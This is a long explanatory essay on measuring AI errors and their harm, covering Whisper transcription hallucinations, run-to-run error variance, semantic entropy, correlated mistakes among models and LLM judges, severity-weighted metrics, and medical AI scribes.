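The full comparison would need a model with an open training set, because OpenAI hasn't published Whisper's training data. Graders might also recognize invented texts by odd phrases, such as the "terror knife" in one of Whisper's inventions. Asking them to guess the source of each passage would show how often this happens. The inventions should come from a random sample, but if 1.4% of segments contain hallucinations, finding 300 of them means checking more than 21,000 segments. Recordings without speech don't require this checking, because all the text is invented. Barański and colleagues have published a list of such inventions that is ready for grading.

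None of the studies cited here makes this comparison. The nearest is by Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, who tested whether hallucinated replies in conversations are more like stories than truthful ones. They trained a classifier on Reddit posts to score how story-like a text is, from 0 to 1, and applied it to three existing collections:

| Collection | Who wrote the replies | Hallucinated | Truthful |
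|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | People and older models | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated ones | 0.655 | 0.638 |

Hallucinated replies scored higher in all three collections, which is some evidence that errors lean towards narrative. But the gap is largest where people wrote the replies and very small in the collection with ChatGPT's hallucinations. People who add unsupported details in conversation may well be telling stories, but that is weak evidence about models. Sui and colleagues also didn't compare the replies with training text or measure severity, so a story about a pleasant holiday could score as highly as one about a murder.

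Part of the comparison needed to settle this would take little work. Koenecke and colleagues have published their labels, and researchers can apply for access to the interviews. Graders could apply the same categories to a matching set of sentences that the speakers really said. If 10% of those sentences involved violence, compared with 19% of the inventions, the difference would be about two and a half times its standard error, even counting only the 187 separate recordings. If the figure for real speech were also close to 19%, the inventions would contain no more violence than expected from the speakers' stories.

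## Errors that recur, errors that vary, and errors that models share

The best evidence that model errors are random comes from asking a model the same question many times. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, did this with several reasoning models and found that the longer a model reasons, the more its errors differ from run to run. They split error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

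Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely single runs scatter around that average. Statisticians usually estimate both by training a model several times, but Hägele and colleagues kept each model fixed and ran it repeatedly with different random seeds. For multiple-choice questions, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt. Their main measure is error-incoherence, the share of the total error that comes from variance:

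$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}(q_i)}{\sum_i \text{error}(q_i)}$$

where $q_i$ is the $i$-th question. If a model gives the same wrong answers on every run, its error-incoherence is 0. If its average answers are right and all its error comes from scatter, the value is 1.

The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs, and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 runs per question. In every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

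Long reasoning can be a sign of a hard question, so Hägele and colleagues split the runs on each question at the median reasoning length. The longer runs had much higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. Setting a larger reasoning budget slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

As the Qwen3 models got larger, up to 32 billion parameters, error-incoherence fell on easy general-knowledge questions and tended to rise on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. The larger models still made less error overall at every level of difficulty. Bias shrank at a similar rate on easy and hard questions, but variance shrank much more slowly on the hard ones, so variance made up a growing share of the remaining error there.

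### Varied answers with narrow content

High error-incoherence doesn't mean that the content of the errors is neutral. Suppose a question has four options and A is correct. Write each answer as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and measure error by the sum of squared differences from the right answer. (This is one of three versions of the calculation that Hägele and colleagues tried, with similar results.) Four imaginary models then score as follows:

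| Answers over many runs | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| B, C and D equally often | 1.33 | 0.67 | 33% |
| A half the time, B half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| A nine times in ten, otherwise B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The model with the highest error-incoherence gives the same wrong answer every time it errs, so anyone who knew its record could predict the content of its next error. The model that spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options, as content-neutral noise would, scores only 33%. Error-incoherence depends heavily on how often a model is right, and we can learn little from it about which wrong answers the model gives.

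Error-incoherence also depends on what counts as the same answer. Suppose someone talks about baking and then falls silent, and ten runs of a speech recogniser fill the silence with ten different sentences, such as "whisk the eggs" and "grease the tin". If each sentence counts as a separate answer, the same calculation gives 45%. Grouping the sentences by theme gives 0%, because every run produced a baking instruction. Ten sentences on ten unrelated subjects would score 45% either way. The two peanut-butter transcripts are a real example of different sentences on one theme.

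Hägele and colleagues' software task doesn't settle the question, because they recorded which tests each program failed, not what was wrong with the code. They came closer to measuring content with open-ended safety questions, where they converted the answers to numerical representations of meaning and measured their spread. But that spread can't show that content is neutral without a comparison, such as the spread among answers to unrelated questions.

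### The dispute over "incoherence"

The study drew criticism on the forum LessWrong, mostly about its implications for future AI. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the paper's "incoherence" has little to do with the ordinary meaning of the word. Under the paper's measure, a broken model that gives the same output for every input would count as extremely coherent, while a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as very incoherent even though it makes almost no errors. RobertM also considers the results on model size mixed at best, since error-incoherence in Google's Gemma 3 models fell as the models got larger on four of five groups of questions.

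The researchers accepted part of this criticism. In one reply, they proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term and agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligence. The paper now uses "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein, the senior author, apologised for a hastily written blog post but defended the paper, pointing out that more intelligent systems were more incoherent in two of three settings.

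But those two settings are weak evidence about chatbots. One is a survey in which people ranked AI models, animals, organisations and well-known humans. The other is a set of small networks that the researchers trained to imitate a mathematical optimisation procedure. The setting with language models gave the mixed result. In the revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship with model intelligence "inconsistent" and describe the link between longer tasks and variance as their "most robust finding".

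*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* accepts this link but offers a different explanation. On many questions, a short argument can make only one or two options look plausible, while a long one can justify more. Answers from longer runs would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model was answering. If so, the variation would be structured, because the answers would spread over the options that someone could plausibly argue for.

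Variation can also have an identifiable cause. *The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes* suggests that in long tasks, models often lose track of something they read early on. It proposes repeating that information just before the decisive step to see whether the error disappears, but doesn't run the test.

### What running a model again can catch

Whether errors vary or recur matters a great deal for automatic checks, many of which work by running the model again. A well-known example is semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues developed to detect confabulations. They sample ten answers to a question, group them by meaning and calculate

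$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x) \log P(c \mid x)$$

where $P(c \mid x)$ is the probability that an answer to question $x$ belongs to group $c$. Using natural logarithms and estimating these probabilities by counting, ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0. An even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and ten different meanings give 2.30. A high value is a warning that the model may be making up its answer.

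Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. On average, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Measuring entropy over exact wording instead of meaning gave 69%. But grouping by meaning failed when a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998. The method treated these as different answers and wrongly flagged a confabulation.

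An error that recurs on every run has zero semantic entropy, just like a reliable correct answer. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which measures semantic entropy, "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad". In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested the method separately on such errors. They called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's most probable answer. Across four models and two question sets, semantic entropy ranked varying errors above correct answers 82% to 92% of the time. For self-consistent errors, the figure was 36% to 54%, about the same as guessing or worse. This poor result follows almost by definition, because Tan and colleagues selected these errors for not varying, while correct answers sometimes do vary.

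They counted varying and self-consistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models on short factual questions. Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Running a larger model again therefore reveals a smaller share of its errors. This fits what Hägele and colleagues found on easy questions. On long and difficult tasks, where variance accounts for more of the error, running the model again should catch more mistakes.

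Averaging several answers has the same limitation. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question, and variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers while bias stayed the same. For the imaginary model that chooses A or B with equal probability, averaging ten runs would reduce the error from 1 to 0.55, but no number of runs would bring it below 0.5.

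Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, gives an extreme example of a recurring error. He asked GPT-4o nine multiple-choice questions without the passages they were based on, running each question 1,200 times with the options in random order. On each of three questions, the model chose one particular wrong answer more than 99% of the time. When he also removed the question and asked the model only to pick from the list, it still chose certain options much more often than others. In one case the favored option was the same wrong answer as before, so something about the wording of the options must have influenced the choice.

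Koenecke and colleagues compared two runs of Whisper, so they missed hallucinations that were the same both times. Their figure of 1.4% is therefore probably an undercount. If a third of all hallucinating segments had produced identical hallucinations, the true rate would be 2.1%, but nobody measured the actual share. The researchers also didn't count text in the wrong language, such as a Chinese phrase that repeats and ends with "thanks for watching".

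### When a second model makes the same mistake

A different model might catch an error that the original model keeps repeating. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) therefore proposes combining answers from several models before taking a vote or calculating semantic entropy. This helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined this using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice results:

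| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both models are wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for these similarities. Choosing two strong models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee that their mistakes will be independent.

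These shared errors distort automatic grading. Kim and colleagues tested using one model's answers as the answer key for another. The grading model marks a wrong answer as correct when it gave the same wrong answer, and marks a right answer as wrong when its own answer is wrong. Suppose the grading model is right on 80% of questions, the other model is right on 60%, and both are right on 55%. Both are then wrong on 15%. If they give the same wrong answer on a third of these, the measured accuracy is 55% plus 5%, or 60%, which matches the true accuracy. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of these, the measured accuracy rises to 64%. In Kim and colleagues' data, graders generally overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones.

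Bradley found that 37 models shared errors on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. For each pair of models, he compared the number of matching wrong answers with the number expected from independent, evenly spread guesses. The median pair was 13.15 standard deviations above chance, and the lowest was 2.97. These figures rule out chance but don't measure the size of the agreement. Both models in a typical pair missed about 4,600 of the same questions. With that many questions, 13 standard deviations would correspond to agreement only about six percentage points above chance, much less than the gap of about 30 points on the HuggingFace leaderboard.

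All 37 models missed the same 160 questions. If they had guessed at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular wrong answer to each question, but the actual share was spread fairly evenly between that figure and 100%. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" answer. Six of those questions were faulty, with either an incorrect answer key or more than one correct option. Near-unanimous agreement can therefore mean that the question is faulty and the models are right, though Bradley considers such questions exceptional.

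Models can share errors because the questions are faulty, their training is similar, or some wrong options are tempting. They can also share errors when one learns from another's output, as when a translation model copied toxic phrases from its teacher model.

Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The denominator includes questions that Llama answered correctly, while Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models missed. The findings seem to conflict, but both can be true if a second model often answers correctly and tends to make the same mistake when it doesn't.

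A second model can help detect errors even without answering the question itself. Tan and colleagues trained a classifier to detect errors from the original model's internal activity, then added the internal activity of a second model as it read the same answer. When they trained and tested the classifier on the same kind of questions, this raised its score on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93, where guessing scores 0.5.

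### How much a panel of judges is worth

Developers often have several models judge an output and take a vote. If the judges' errors are correlated, the panel provides less evidence than its size suggests. The number of independent judges that would be worth as much is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging $n$ independent votes divides the variance by $n$, but averaging correlated votes divides it only by $n_{\text{eff}}$.

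In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine judges had an average error correlation ($\bar\rho$) of 0.391, which made them equivalent to 2.18 independent votes ($n_{\text{eff}}$). All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise $n_{\text{eff}}$ above $1/\bar\rho$, which is less than 2.6.

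Other panels gave similar results. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shopping, 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. The panel still outperformed each of its members.

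The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were equivalent to 3.51 independent votes. Ignoring the correlation between judges also makes weak results look convincing. In repeated samples of 100 comparisons between two responses, a test that treated every vote as independent found a statistically significant difference 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that counted each comparison only once.

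### Calculating false agreement

With two checkers, the worst case is false agreement, in which both accept the same false claim and neither raises an alarm. The formula from Gorbett and colleagues that appeared earlier gives its frequency, and the derivation is short. Let $E_1$ be 1 when the first checker accepts a false claim and 0 when it rejects it, and define $E_2$ in the same way for the other checker. The product $E_1E_2$ is 1 only when both accept the claim, so the average of this product is the rate of false agreement. By the definition of covariance,

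$$\mathbb{E}[E_1E_2] = \mathbb{E}[E_1]\,\mathbb{E}[E_2] + \text{Cov}(E_1, E_2)$$

The averages of $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$. The covariance is the correlation $\rho$ multiplied by the two standard deviations, and a variable that is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Therefore,

$$\text{FA} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

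For checkers with the error rates used earlier, 10% and 5%, the formula gives:

| Correlation | False agreement | Share of the better checker's errors that disagreement reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% | 56% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% | 43% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5% | 0% |

The correlation can't reach 1 here because the weaker checker makes twice as many errors as the stronger one, so the stronger one can share at most half of them.

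Gorbett and colleagues measured false agreement among 15 open models from five families, using claims from five datasets. They took each model's verdict both from its yes-or-no answer and from a classifier trained on its internal activity. After adjusting for how often each method yielded a yes, they found that both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims when judged by their answers and 9.1% when judged by the classifiers. Almost all of the improvement came from greater accuracy. The product $p_1p_2$, which is the rate expected if the two models' errors were independent, fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%.

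Pairing models from different families, a common way to avoid shared errors, made little difference to false agreement. With one type of classifier, the correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 between them, yet false agreement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% between them. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 within families to 0.35 between them, while false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

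Part of the explanation is that two of the families contained only one model each. These models were less accurate than average and could appear only in mixed pairs. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, mixing families reduced false agreement by about one percentage point with one classifier and not at all with the other. Lower correlation has a limited effect because about half of false agreement comes from the product of the error rates. False agreement varied much more between pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring a particular pair is more informative than knowing which families its models belong to.

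### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to measure part of it without knowing this. They give both models two statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they have accepted the same false statement, whichever one it is. The share of statement pairs on which this happens is called the consistency floor, because false agreement can't be lower.

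Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false statement in ten of them. In six of those ten, both also accept the true statement, so false agreement is 10% and the consistency floor is 6%. In the other four, both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, and these errors can't be distinguished from correct verdicts without an answer key.

After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the lower bound on false agreement covered 30% to 78% of the actual amount, depending on the dataset. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Without an answer key, the bound could establish that at least 2% to 11% were false.

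Like running a model again, the floor detects only inconsistency, so it is close to zero for models that rarely contradict themselves, even if they share many errors. Computing it also requires pairs of statements in which exactly one is true, and someone has to write these for each new use. All the claims in the study came from existing datasets. Gorbett and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that errors may be more strongly correlated when one model checks text that another has written.

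## Estimating harm: why the error rate is not enough

A false claim that slips past two checkers may matter to nobody, or it may change a patient's treatment. An error rate counts both cases alike. Estimating harm requires knowing what kinds of error a system makes, how often people catch each kind, and how much damage the rest do:

$$H = \sum_k r_k\,u_k\,s_k$$

Here $H$ is the expected harm per output, $r_k$ is the rate of errors of kind $k$, $u_k$ is the chance that such an error goes unnoticed, and $s_k$ is its severity.

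If all kinds of error are equally severe and equally noticeable, $u$ and $s$ are constants, and harm is proportional to the error rate. Comparing two systems by their error rates requires only that their errors do the same harm on average, as they would if both systems made the same mix of errors. This assumption is risky when errors are structured, because one system may tend to repeat text in a loop while another invents plausible sentences.

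Severity has to be multiplied by the chance of going unnoticed separately for each kind of error. Suppose half of a system's errors are wild inventions with a severity of 10, which readers catch nine times in ten, and half are plausible slips with a severity of 1, which they never catch. The average harm per error is then 1. Multiplying the average severity (5.5) by the average chance of going unnoticed (55%) would give 3.0, about three times the correct figure. If readers never caught the severe errors but easily spotted the mild ones, the same shortcut would give too low a figure.

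Medical notes can contain both obvious errors and plausible ones. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes an AI scribe, a tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. The scribe replaced the stomach drug pantoprazole with the Dutch word for "plant care", which any doctor would question. It also wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a cardiologist's note after a patient had talked about past cancer treatment. The clinic caught both errors, but the second reads like ordinary medical advice.

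An invented comparison shows how much the mix can matter. Two systems each produce 10,000 outputs:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2% | 1% |
| Errors | 200 | 100 |
| Share of errors that are harmful | 1% | 38% |
| Harmful errors | 2 | 38 |

System B has half System A's error rate but 19 times as many harmful errors. To match A's number of harmful errors with the same mix of errors, B would have to cut its error rate to about 0.05%. Otherwise, readers would have to catch about 95% of B's harmful errors and none of A's.

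### Harmful transcripts in the Whisper study

The 38% in this example is the share of Whisper's hallucinated transcripts that Koenecke and colleagues put in a harmful category. They found 312 hallucinated transcripts among the 26,280 that two runs produced, or 1.2%, and 38% of that is about 45 harmful transcripts per 10,000. Using their other well-known figure, 1.4%, in place of 1.2% would overstate this as 54 per 10,000, because the 1.4% is the share of segments (187 of 13,140) with a hallucination in at least one of the two runs.

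Each of these transcripts covers only about one sentence, so a rate that looks negligible per transcript seems more serious over an hour-long interview. The two runs each processed nearly 40 hours of recordings and together produced about 119 harmful transcripts, or about one and a half per hour of audio.

This count of potentially harmful errors still does not estimate harm. Nobody relied on the transcripts, so the study has no data on how often readers would notice the invented text or what damage would follow. The count also gives "Thanks for watching and Electric Unicorn" the same weight as an invented killing.

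The figure doesn't carry over to other speakers, because the recordings are interviews in American English with a standard set of topics, and about 41% of the segments come from people with aphasia. It doesn't carry over to current models either, since Whisper had already improved by December 2023. Koenecke and colleagues reran a random sample of 250 segments that month and found one new hallucination, in which Whisper invented a person named Dorothy Maxwell. One case in 250 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.01% to 2.2%, so this sample can't show how far the overall rate had fallen.

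### When a few obvious errors dominate the average

An error rate can also make a system look more harmful than it is. On 4,694 clips of real Malaysian speech, Zolkepli measured a word error rate (WER) of 60.7% for a Malaysian version of Whisper turbo and 31.8% for OpenAI's own turbo model. When Zolkepli left out the roughly 1% of clips in which the Malaysian model repeated a token at least six times in a row, the Malaysian model's WER fell to 33.9%.

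This is possible because WER counts inserted words without limit. If the looping clips were of typical length, the model made about 27 word errors in them for every word spoken. On speech mixed with noise, leaving out the loops lowered the model's WER from 58.7% to 25.6%, which is lower than any other model's WER in the test with nothing left out.

Such a loop is unlikely to go unnoticed, because most readers would spot it at once and simple software could flag it. Koenecke and colleagues point out that a loop can preserve the speaker's meaning, as when Whisper kept repeating that Cinderella was wearing a pretty dress. Loops matter more when a program processes the transcript and nobody reads it, or when the repeated words replace speech. For human readers, this model's tendency to leave out real speech is probably more dangerous, because the transcript gives no sign that a sentence is missing.

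### Clinicians' grades for misheard words

*WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) tested how well WER reflects the clinical severity of errors. Commercial systems from Google and Deepgram transcribed patients' speech from 21 real calls after cataract surgery and 21 mock primary-care consultations. Two clinicians compared 298 faulty transcripts with what the patients had said. They judged whether each error, if uncorrected, would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition, and whether its clinical impact would have been minimal or significant.

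WER had a rank correlation of only 0.21 with these grades, where 0 means no relation. The best of 28 automatic measures, a model that predicts whether one text implies another, reached 0.42. Even so, WER was about 15 points higher on average for transcripts with a significant impact than for those with none.

Two examples show how the word error rate (WER) can mislead. A doctor asked a patient with shallow breathing about swollen lips and a closing throat. The patient's answer began "Not throat", which was transcribed as "not so". The WER was only 12%, but clinicians graded the impact as significant because the transcript no longer ruled out a sign of a life-threatening allergic reaction. Another patient, asked about nausea, said "been feeling fine actually", which was transcribed as "it's sitting fine actually". The WER was 33%, but the clinicians saw no impact.

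Ellis and colleagues included only faulty transcripts and deliberately added some with high error rates, so the average WER was about 51%. The correlation could differ in ordinary use. The clinicians also had to assume that nobody would correct the error, so their grades measure its severity but not the chance that it would go unnoticed.

Any count of wrong details has the same problem. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports 46 errors among 2,160 details from simulated medication histories, or about 2%. Nine were wrong dates of birth, and another was a record that listed a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies. All ten count equally toward the error rate, although a clinic can check a birth date against its records more easily than it can discover an unrecorded allergy.

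### Medical notes and translations

The largest set of severity grades for medical notes comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They ran 18 experiments of 25 consultations each, mostly to compare ways of prompting GPT-4 to write the notes. Fifty doctors took part in checking the notes sentence by sentence. Two reviewers checked each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if leaving it uncorrected could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

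| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) | 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) |
| Share that were major | 44% | 17% |
| Number of major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm. That holds for a single error, but omissions were nine times as numerous and made up 77% of all major errors. Omissions may also go unnoticed more often, because a doctor checking the note has to remember what is missing from it.

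The choice between prompts can depend on how one weighs hallucinations against omissions. In 25 notes, one of the two best setups made one major hallucination and ten major omissions, while the other made two major hallucinations and no major omissions. Leaving minor errors aside, the first is safer only if a major hallucination does more than ten times as much harm as a major omission. Such small counts are also unreliable, since finding no major omissions in 25 notes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11% of notes.

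Asgari and colleagues also sorted major errors by likelihood and consequence, using a grid they adapted from medical device certification. The grid is easy to use but coarse. Its "medium" likelihood runs from 10% to 60%, so two errors in the same cell can differ sixfold in expected harm.

The model dates from 2023, and the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product used some of the prompts. They also had clinicians write notes from the same kind of transcripts, and the clinicians' notes contained slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions than the model's. A hospital deciding whether to adopt a scribe needs to know how much harm the scribe's notes would cause compared with the notes doctors would otherwise write.

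Other studies rate whole notes instead of individual errors. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024), the model's notes averaged 4.06 out of 5 for patient safety and physicians' notes averaged 4.50. These averages can't show whether many of the model's notes were slightly worse or a few were dangerous.

Translation researchers widely use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scoring system that weights errors by severity. Professional translators mark each error in a text and grade it. In the version that Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google published in 2021, a minor error usually adds 1 penalty point, a major error 5, a minor punctuation error 0.1, and a translation with no real relation to the source 25. Naming North Korea when the speaker meant Iran would probably count as one major error, adding as many points as five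 slightly awkward word choices.

MQM comes closer to measuring harm than a plain error count does, but its weights reflect the quality of a translation, not the consequences of using it. It also doesn't account for the chance that an error goes unnoticed. A reader who doesn't know the source language may see at once that a translation that keeps repeating itself is broken, but has no way to tell that a fluent one names the wrong country.

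### Transcription in hospitals

These questions reached a wide public in October 2024, when the Associated Press published *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024), which reported on Whisper's use in medicine. Schellmann was also one of Koenecke's co-authors. More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla, although OpenAI warned against using Whisper in "high-risk domains". Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million medical visits.

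Nabla's tool deleted the original audio, which the company said was for data safety. Clinicians had to edit and approve each note, but they couldn't check a doubtful sentence against the recording. Deleting the audio doesn't change the error rate, but it makes errors more likely to go unnoticed.

A researcher told Burke and Schellmann that he had found hallucinations in eight out of ten transcripts of public meetings. This can be consistent with the 1.2% rate, which is per sentence. If each sentence independently had a 1.2% chance of producing a hallucination, a meeting of about 135 sentences would have an 80% chance of at least one. We can't estimate from either rate how many of the 7 million visits led to a harmful note, because Nabla had adapted the model to medical language and added a step that summarises the conversation. Burke and Schellmann also note that medical confidentiality makes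 it hard to learn how the transcripts affect patients.

AI scribes have since spread, and much of the public evidence of harm still consists of individual cases. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the patient watchdog Healthwatch England warned about errors in the 27 scribes then in use in England's health service. One scribe dropped "null" from the test result "null demyelination", and the patient was told of nerve damage that the test had not found. Another recorded that a doctor had advised a patient to keep taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned. The UK regulator had not classified the scribes as medical devices, so they did not have to pass its tests of safety and effectiveness before use.

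Patients often noticed these errors, which shows that some get past the doctor who approves the note. But we can't calculate an error rate from a collection of complaints, which also leaves out every error that nobody noticed.

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports an error rate for three commercial scribes, which wrote 565 notes on 142 recorded or scripted consultations. An AI model searched the notes for possible errors, and two models from different companies tried to refute each one. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. Two doctors checked separate samples of the surviving errors and upheld 32 of 33 in total.

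The errors were concentrated in allergy and medication details, invented patient identities, and physical examinations that never took place. Two of the products recorded examinations during telephone consultations. In one case, the clinician said that an examination was impossible, but the note described the patient's rash under the examination heading. The model probably fills in this section because medical notes usually include one, much as captioning models mention an absent fork when describing a plate of food. Some of the errors would be rarer in hospitals that give the scribe access to patient records. When invented identities and dates are excluded, 24.8% of notes contained an error.

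### The case for error rates

Software can calculate WER once someone has made a correct transcript, and two laboratories that use the same recordings and scoring rules will get the same figure for the same output. But severity grades need experts, who often disagree. The two clinicians in Ellis and colleagues' study gave the same grade in 79% of cases, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance. When a physician regraded 20 of the errors in Fox and colleagues' study, 16 grades matched the originals and 4 were higher.

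An AI judge could make grading cheaper. In Ellis and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the clinicians' agreed grades in 90% of 50 test cases, while the clinicians' initial grades matched in 94% and 80%. But the researchers had tuned the instructions for Gemini, and other models did worse with the same instructions. Several of the researchers work for Ufonia, the company that ran the cataract calls.

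Severity also depends on use. "Thank you for watching" is a nuisance at the end of a podcast transcript, but in a police interview transcript it could make a reader doubt the rest of the record. A developer can't assign one severity to an error that will appear in both settings.

These are good reasons to keep measuring WER. They apply less well to hallucination rates, which also depend on judgement. Fox and colleagues gave one model the same 1,295 possible errors with two instructions. It confirmed 9.3% under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. Differences in standards may help explain the range of published hallucination rates for medical summaries, which *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* reports as 1.47% to 61.6%. That paper also cites a review by Bednarczyk and colleagues in which only one of 30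 studies had analysed the risk to patients.

A large enough fall in the error rate reduces harm whatever the mix of errors. A system with fewer than 45 hallucinations per 10,000 transcripts would produce fewer harmful ones than Whisper did in 2023, even if every one were harmful. Reaching that rate from 1.2% requires a cut of about 62%. OpenAI's reported 89% reduction for its December 2025 model would be more than enough if it applied to these interviews, but nobody has tested whether it does.

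This argument assumes that the remaining harmful errors are no more severe than before and that people still catch the same share of them. The second assumption may be wrong, because people who rarely find mistakes may stop looking for them. If the error rate halves while the chance of an error going unnoticed doubles, expected harm per output stays the same. Total harm also depends on how much people use the system, so a tenfold increase in use would outweigh an 89% reduction in harm per output.

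### Who is exposed to the errors

An average over all users can hide a group with much higher risk. Suppose a system has an error rate of 10% for 2% of its users and 1% for everyone else, and all users use it equally often. The overall rate is 1.18%. If the developer halves the rate for the majority, the overall rate falls to 0.69%, but the rate for the smaller group is still 10%.

How unequal the exposure looks depends on the unit. Koenecke and colleagues compared speakers with and without aphasia by segment, and their averages for segment length allow two other comparisons:

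| Segments with hallucinations | Speakers with aphasia | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of segments | 1.7% (92 of 5,335) | 1.2% (95 of 7,805) |
| Per hour of audio | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Per 10,000 words spoken | 14 | 8 |

Speakers with aphasia talk more slowly than the control group, so an hour of their speech contains fewer words and segments, and they are exposed to fewer hallucinations per hour. But a patient describing symptoms has a certain amount to say, however long it takes, and speakers with aphasia are exposed to nearly twice as many hallucinations as the control group for the same number of words.

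An update that helps everyone can leave such a gap in place or widen it. Among segments that had previously produced hallucinations, 9 of 92 from speakers with aphasia still did in December 2023, compared with 3 of 95 from the control group. These numbers are so small that chance could explain the difference.

People also differ in their ability to notice errors. Deaf viewers often can't check captions against the sound as hearing viewers can. Christian Vogler, who is deaf and directs a technology access programme at Gallaudet University, told Burke and Schellmann that deaf and hard-of-hearing people can't identify fabrications "hidden amongst all this other text". The expected harm is therefore higher for them, even when the captions and error rate are the same.

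Sometimes the person at risk never sees the transcript. Koenecke and colleagues give the example of employers who transcribe video interviews and use software to score the applicants. If the recogniser adds a violent sentence after a long pause, an applicant with a speech impairment could be rejected without learning that the transcript contained that sentence.

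## Choosing which outputs people review

To learn how often a system's errors could do harm, people have to read some of its outputs, and they usually have time for only a few. The simplest way to choose is uniform random checking, which gives every output the same chance of selection. If a share $p$ of all outputs is harmful, the chance of seeing no harmful case in $n$ reviews is

$$(1-p)^n$$

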